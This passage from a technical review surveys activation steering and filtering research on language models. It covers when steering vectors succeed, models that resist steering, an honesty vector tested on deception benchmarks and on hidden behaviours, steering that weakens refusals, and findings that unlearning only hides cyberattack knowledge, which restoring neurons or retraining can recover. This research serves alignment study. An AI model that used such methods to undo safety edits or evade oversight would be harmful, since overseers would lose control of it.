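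The correlation between agreement and the size of the shift is partly a result of the set-up. If all the differences have the same length, the length of their mean, m, is that length multiplied by the agreement. Braun did not rescale the vectors, so a behaviour with an agreement of 0.2 was pushed a third as hard as one with an agreement of 0.6. The share of questions on which steering backfired is better evidence, because it depends mainly on the direction of the push.

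Steering success also correlated significantly with how well the two kinds of hidden state separate along m. The failures probably don't come from using too few examples, because for most behaviours a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. The vectors Braun built from seven kinds of prompt pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so a behaviour may have no single correct direction. A shorter paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports the same two predictors of success.

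Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation but do not prove it. The tests covered one model and scored only the choice between two answer tokens, and many of the questions were about the model itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered four models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026). They found that the directions controlling a model's reports about its risk-taking are largely separate from those controlling its behaviour in a risk-taking task. A vector that changes a model's answers on a questionnaire may therefore not change its behaviour.

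Low agreement affects a spectral filter differently from a steering vector. In the example with agreement 0.6, averaging d d^T gives eigenvalues of 9 along q_1 and 16 along q_2. The constant shift accounts for 9/25 of their sum, which is the agreement squared. The steering vector ignores q_2, but SRF with α = 1 would damp it more than q_1, with a gain of 0.06 along q_2 and 0.10 along q_1. The filter could work where the vector fails if deviations in either direction along q_2 cause errors, but it would suppress q_2 for no benefit if q_2 only reflects differences in wording between the two captions.

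### Predicting success from the first tokens

Agreement can help predict which behaviours a vector will control, but not which prompts it will work on. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome of each steering attempt from the first few tokens of the answer. They generated 1.4 million steered answers, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small models and a range of strengths. They built the vectors by difference in means or from a linear classifier. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer is no longer coherent). Its labels agreed well with those of three people on a sample of 600 answers.

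The table gives the percentage of successful answers. Low-level concepts concern form, such as emoji or capital letters. Mid-level concepts concern what the answer does, such as asking a question, and high-level concepts concern persona or topic.

| Model | Vector | All | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | difference in means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| | classifier | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
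| Gemma-2-2B | difference in means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| | classifier | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | difference in means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| | classifier | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

These rates cover all the strengths tested, including many that were too weak or too strong, so they understate what careful tuning can achieve. But no fixed strength worked well overall, because the range of effective strengths differs widely between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts.

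To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write six tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model. They compared the hidden states at several layers and gave the results to a classifier made of decision trees. The most useful measurements were the steering vector's cosine with the steered state and its cosine with the change in the state. The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the classifier's total feature importance.

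Macro-F1 averages the predictor's F1 scores for the three outcomes (understeered, successful and oversteered). With difference in means, it was about 0.80 for new prompts with familiar concepts and 0.72 for 30 new concepts. With the classifier's vectors, it was 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.65 to 0.69, respectively. The predictor was better at detecting oversteering than at confirming success. It detected 87% to 93% of oversteered answers but classified 20% to 37% of successful ones as understeered.

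Even so, the predictor helps find a good strength with fewer generated tokens. Fan and colleagues ranked the strengths for each prompt by predicted success, generated full answers for up to 20 of them, and stopped at the first success. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, with 11% of the generated tokens. The predictor also needed only about 40% as many tokens as a simpler search that starts with the weakest strength and stops at the first success, which is a fairer comparison.

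*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines whether a direction points toward the desired output token. In a test on refusals, its measure correlated at 0.945 with the effect of steering, but the paper leaves systematic tests on longer answers to future work. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes a geometric reason why the same vector can work on one input and fail on another. Under this hypothesis, a concept has a central axis, and steering works only in some sectors of the plane perpendicular to it.

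### One vector, four tasks

Most steering research relies on some form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in its hidden states. Two further claims usually go with it, that a longer component along the direction means more of the concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each.

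In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one vector together with four strengths. Adding the vector at each strength steers the model toward a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not toward the other three. The second experiment produced two vectors that each steer toward their own task, while their sum steers toward an unrelated third task. Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, raising the likelihood of the desired answers and penalizing other changes to the model's predictions.

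A few artificial neurons show how this can happen. Let x be the strength of v, and suppose three neurons together compute

max(x − 1, 0) − 2 max(x − 2, 0) + max(x − 3, 0)

The result is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3 onward. Four such groups, each responding to a different range of x, would give one direction four separate effects.

The second result needs two coordinates, x for the first vector and y for the second. If the three tasks respond to max(x − y, 0), max(y − x, 0) and max(x + y − 1, 0), then the first vector alone (x = 1, y = 0) activates only the first task, and the second alone activates only the second. Their sum (x = y = 1) activates only the third. Feed-forward blocks consist of neurons much like these, so unsurprisingly some network could behave this way. The new finding is that ordinary language models contain such directions and that training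 can find them.

These results refute the claim that every direction represents the same concept at every strength, but they do not show that exceptions are common. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and that additive steering and linear classifiers often work well, but argues that researchers should not rely on linearity and should test each intervention thoroughly.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because a search through thousands of dimensions can find combinations that never occur in normal use. Hewitt replies that averages of hidden states are not obviously more natural, and asks critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. This is a fair reply to anyone defending the hypothesis as a general law. But someone using a difference in means needs to know how often such a vector behaves like this, and Fan and colleagues'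 data are somewhat reassuring. The share of understeered answers fell steadily as they raised the strength. If the vectors had often produced some other coherent behaviour at high strength, that share should have risen again.

A soft filter, like a steering vector, assumes that a smaller coefficient means less of the unwanted behaviour. Along a direction like Hewitt's, reducing the coefficient could instead replace that behaviour with another. The second experiment matters for any filter that damps several modes, because damping two modes together may cause harm even if damping either one alone does not.

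Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after, using a sparse autoencoder to break each vector into features. The study covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The vectors may work through something other than the concept, or the autoencoder's dictionary of features may be flawed. Delisle and Tan's repeated training runs on GPT-2 showed how much such a dictionary can depend on its random initialization.

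### Models that return to the topic

Steering can also fail partway through an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by asking them to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated ones. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation while the steering vector was still active.

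In the experiment, McKenzie and colleagues used 38 questions and steering directions from sparse autoencoders. They set the strength of each direction so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers and marked a new attempt wherever the steered model openly started over. They counted an answer as resistance to steering if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

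Llama-3.3-70B started over in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. The other models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, each did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model started over in 7,892 trials. Vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate in the 70B model, 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders. It may not depend on size either, because the 70B model also differs from the others in training and design. The count excludes any recovery in which the model did not openly restart.

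The table compares ordinary steering with two changes that affected the rate in the 70B model:

| Condition | Answers with a new attempt | Answers that improved |
|---|---|---|
| steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 features associated with self-correction switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| instruction to stop when going off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Switching off the 26 features lowered the number of successful corrections from about 185 to 137, while switching off random features with similar activity did not lower it. Corrections were most common at a steering strength slightly below the usual setting. Much stronger steering made the text too repetitive to recover.

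A model can restart its answer without detecting the steering, because reading the irrelevant text can be enough to trigger a correction. McKenzie and colleagues gave the opening of steered answers to the unsteered model, which corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. When they started over, the unsteered model succeeded about 95% of the time and the steered model about half the time.

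The recovery after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues compared continuations under the same steering in 447 cases of successful correction. Continuations scored 8.7 with no relevant text before them and 30.4 after a relevant passage of matching length. The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. They conclude that relevant context explains only about half of the recovery. But they chose these cases because the correction had succeeded, which favours the model's own text. Generating a fresh continuation from each correction would remove this advantage.

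After McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, the model started over more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed.

At 3.8%, resistance is a minor cause of failure for this kind of steering. It could be more common when a user asks the model to check itself, given the 14.8% figure. All these tests steered the model toward irrelevant subjects, where the error is obvious from the text. A model steered toward caution or honesty might be less likely to start over, but McKenzie and colleagues leave such cases for later work.

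### An honesty direction in new settings

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a steering vector can carry over to new settings. They used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For the honesty vector, they wrote 50 scenarios in which a user asks the model about a specific mistake it has made, such as missing a security flaw in a program. They instructed the model to report truthfully in one version and to deflect in the other. They then trained a linear classifier on the average hidden states of the two kinds of answer to get the direction v.

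On AxBench, a classifier's direction was much worse for steering than a difference in means. Here the two directions were nearly the same at every layer, which may explain why the classifier's direction worked. The honest and dishonest states were also well separated, even for single tokens, and Braun's results suggest that steering should work in that case.

Besides ordinary addition, Herbster and colleagues tested two methods that edit a token only if its coefficient p = v·h is below the classifier's boundary b:

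target: replace p with a fixed value t

mirror: replace p with p + 2a(b − p)

With a = 1, the mirror method reflects a token's coefficient p across the boundary b. Suppose b = 1 and the target t = 3. The target method changes the coefficient to 3 for both a clearly dishonest token with p = −2 and a borderline token with p = 0.9. The mirror method changes the dishonest token's coefficient to 4 and the borderline token's to only 1.1. For the tokens they edit, both methods are one-mode filters plus a constant, with a gain on v of 0 for the target method and −1 for the mirror method with a = 1.

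On 112 new scenarios of the same kind, with instructions to deflect, all three methods raised Llama's honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 while keeping the text coherent. Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty vector in four settings that did not resemble its training scenarios:

| Test on Llama-3.3-70B | Comparison | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, honesty when under pressure to lie | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
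| Among Us, games won by the honest side | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench, hidden behaviours found | about 40% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| MASK, after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The baseline is the unsteered model, except on AuditBench, where it is an earlier honesty-steering tool. The first two improvements also appeared on Qwen, but Herbster and colleagues ran the other two tests only on Llama.

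The MASK results are the most direct evidence, because the benchmark measures honesty itself. In Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive the other players, Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors. The impostors may have lost because they told the truth, but an edit that made them play badly in some other way would also raise the other players' win rate. Steering the impostors with the compassion vector from the same study would help separate these explanations. On AuditBench, an investigator tries to uncover behaviours that a model has learned not to admit. The earlier tool's score comes from the benchmark's original paper, so other differences in set-up may have contributed to the gap.

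The last test shows that a vector from an ordinary model can still work after fine-tuning has made the model misaligned. Herbster and colleagues infer that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but a vector can still have a strong effect if the direction has rotated somewhat. The steered model scores 79.4%, well above the 56.3% it scored before fine-tuning, so steering adds honesty beyond reversing the damage. A MASK score does not show whether other kinds of misalignment remain. Vectors for undesirable traits can also have broad effects, as Cao and colleagues showed with vectors from insecure code.

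The three methods differ more in their side effects than in how honest they make the model. Ordinary addition lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of general conversation, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, while the mirror method preserved them best. The target method also lowered these scores when steering Llama toward honesty, because many tokens in ordinary text fell near or below the boundary and the method moved them all the way to t. Over conversations of five or ten turns, the model repeated itself most with addition and least with the mirror method.

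These results are compatible with Goyal and Daumé's finding that steering weakened refusals of reworded harmful requests. Herbster and colleagues tested whether the intended change carries over, while Goyal and Daumé tested whether an existing safeguard remains effective. A vector's intended change can carry over even if the vector weakens a safeguard. Herbster and colleagues list refusal among the behaviours for future study.

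### From one direction to many modes

Braun, Hewitt, and the teams led by Fan, McKenzie and Herbster all edited one direction at a time. The evidence on filters that act on many modes is mostly average benchmark scores. It also includes one favourable transfer test, in which the Wiener filter carried over between text and images on Gemma3-4B, and one failed replication, in which Ali and colleagues found no benefit from Nullu on LLaVA-1.5.

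Average scores don't measure how often a filter makes an individual answer worse. With beam search on LLaVA-1.5, SRF lowered the number of captions with an invented object from about 91 to 74 out of 500. It could have corrected 17 captions and spoiled none, or corrected 60 and spoiled 43. Counting corrected and spoiled captions separately would give the same information as Braun's share of questions on which steering backfired.

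For filters, a natural counterpart to Braun's measure of agreement is the share of each difference's squared length that lies in the leading modes. On Gemma3-4B, the first 16 modes held 94.8% of the total squared length for the calibration pairs, so the filter's modes cover most of what separates those captions. Repeating the calculation on new pairs would show whether the coverage holds, but not whether these modes cause hallucination.

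McKenzie and colleagues' results are less relevant to filters, which remove a component instead of adding an irrelevant one. The "hydra effect", which they mention for contrast, is a closer parallel. When researchers disable one layer, later layers partly compensate without any visible sign in the text. Researchers could check for a similar recovery after filtering by measuring the unwanted component just after the filtered layer and again several layers later.

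### Hidden or removed?

If later layers can restore a component, the edit has only hidden it. Researchers have studied this problem more closely in unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget specific knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They used models that other researchers had trained to forget material on cyberattacks.

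新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

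According to 新智元, the methods hide knowledge in two ways. Some disrupt the model's computation whenever the input is about cybersecurity. Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it near the output. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the correct answers rank first again.

One of the tests was a simple spectral filter. Two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, shift the hidden states in one consistent direction when the model reads a cybersecurity question. Removing that direction with a hard projection reversed much of the training's effect, raising the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

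These findings do not transfer directly to activation filters, because the unlearning methods train a model's weights to remove facts. A filter involves no such training and usually aims to weaken a tendency. For reducing hallucination in everyday use, it may not matter whether the tendency is gone or only suppressed, as long as the captions are accurate. The difference matters more when the target is dangerous knowledge or when someone might try to undo the edit.

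The mathematics of filters also gives reasons to expect that filtering hides information rather than removing it. A later layer could undo a soft filter by dividing by its gains. A hard projection is irreversible, but other modes may carry much of the same information. If a deleted mode has a correlation of 0.9 with one that remains, a linear estimate from the remaining mode recovers 81% of the deleted mode's variance. A merged filter also leaves earlier layers and all attention blocks unchanged, so facts stored there are still available.

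Input-dependent filters also resemble the first kind of unlearning in that they switch on only when they detect certain content. AAC, for example, relies on its probe to detect hallucination, and its edits left the hidden states slightly easier to classify.

Retraining offers a stricter test. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on other facts that could not be inferred from those. According to 新智元, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A similar test for SRF would fine-tune the filtered model on captions that mention a few kinds of object missing from the image, then count how often it mentions other kinds that are absent. An unfiltered model with the same training would serve as the control. The result would also matter to users who want to keep the filter, because fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose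 might weaken it.
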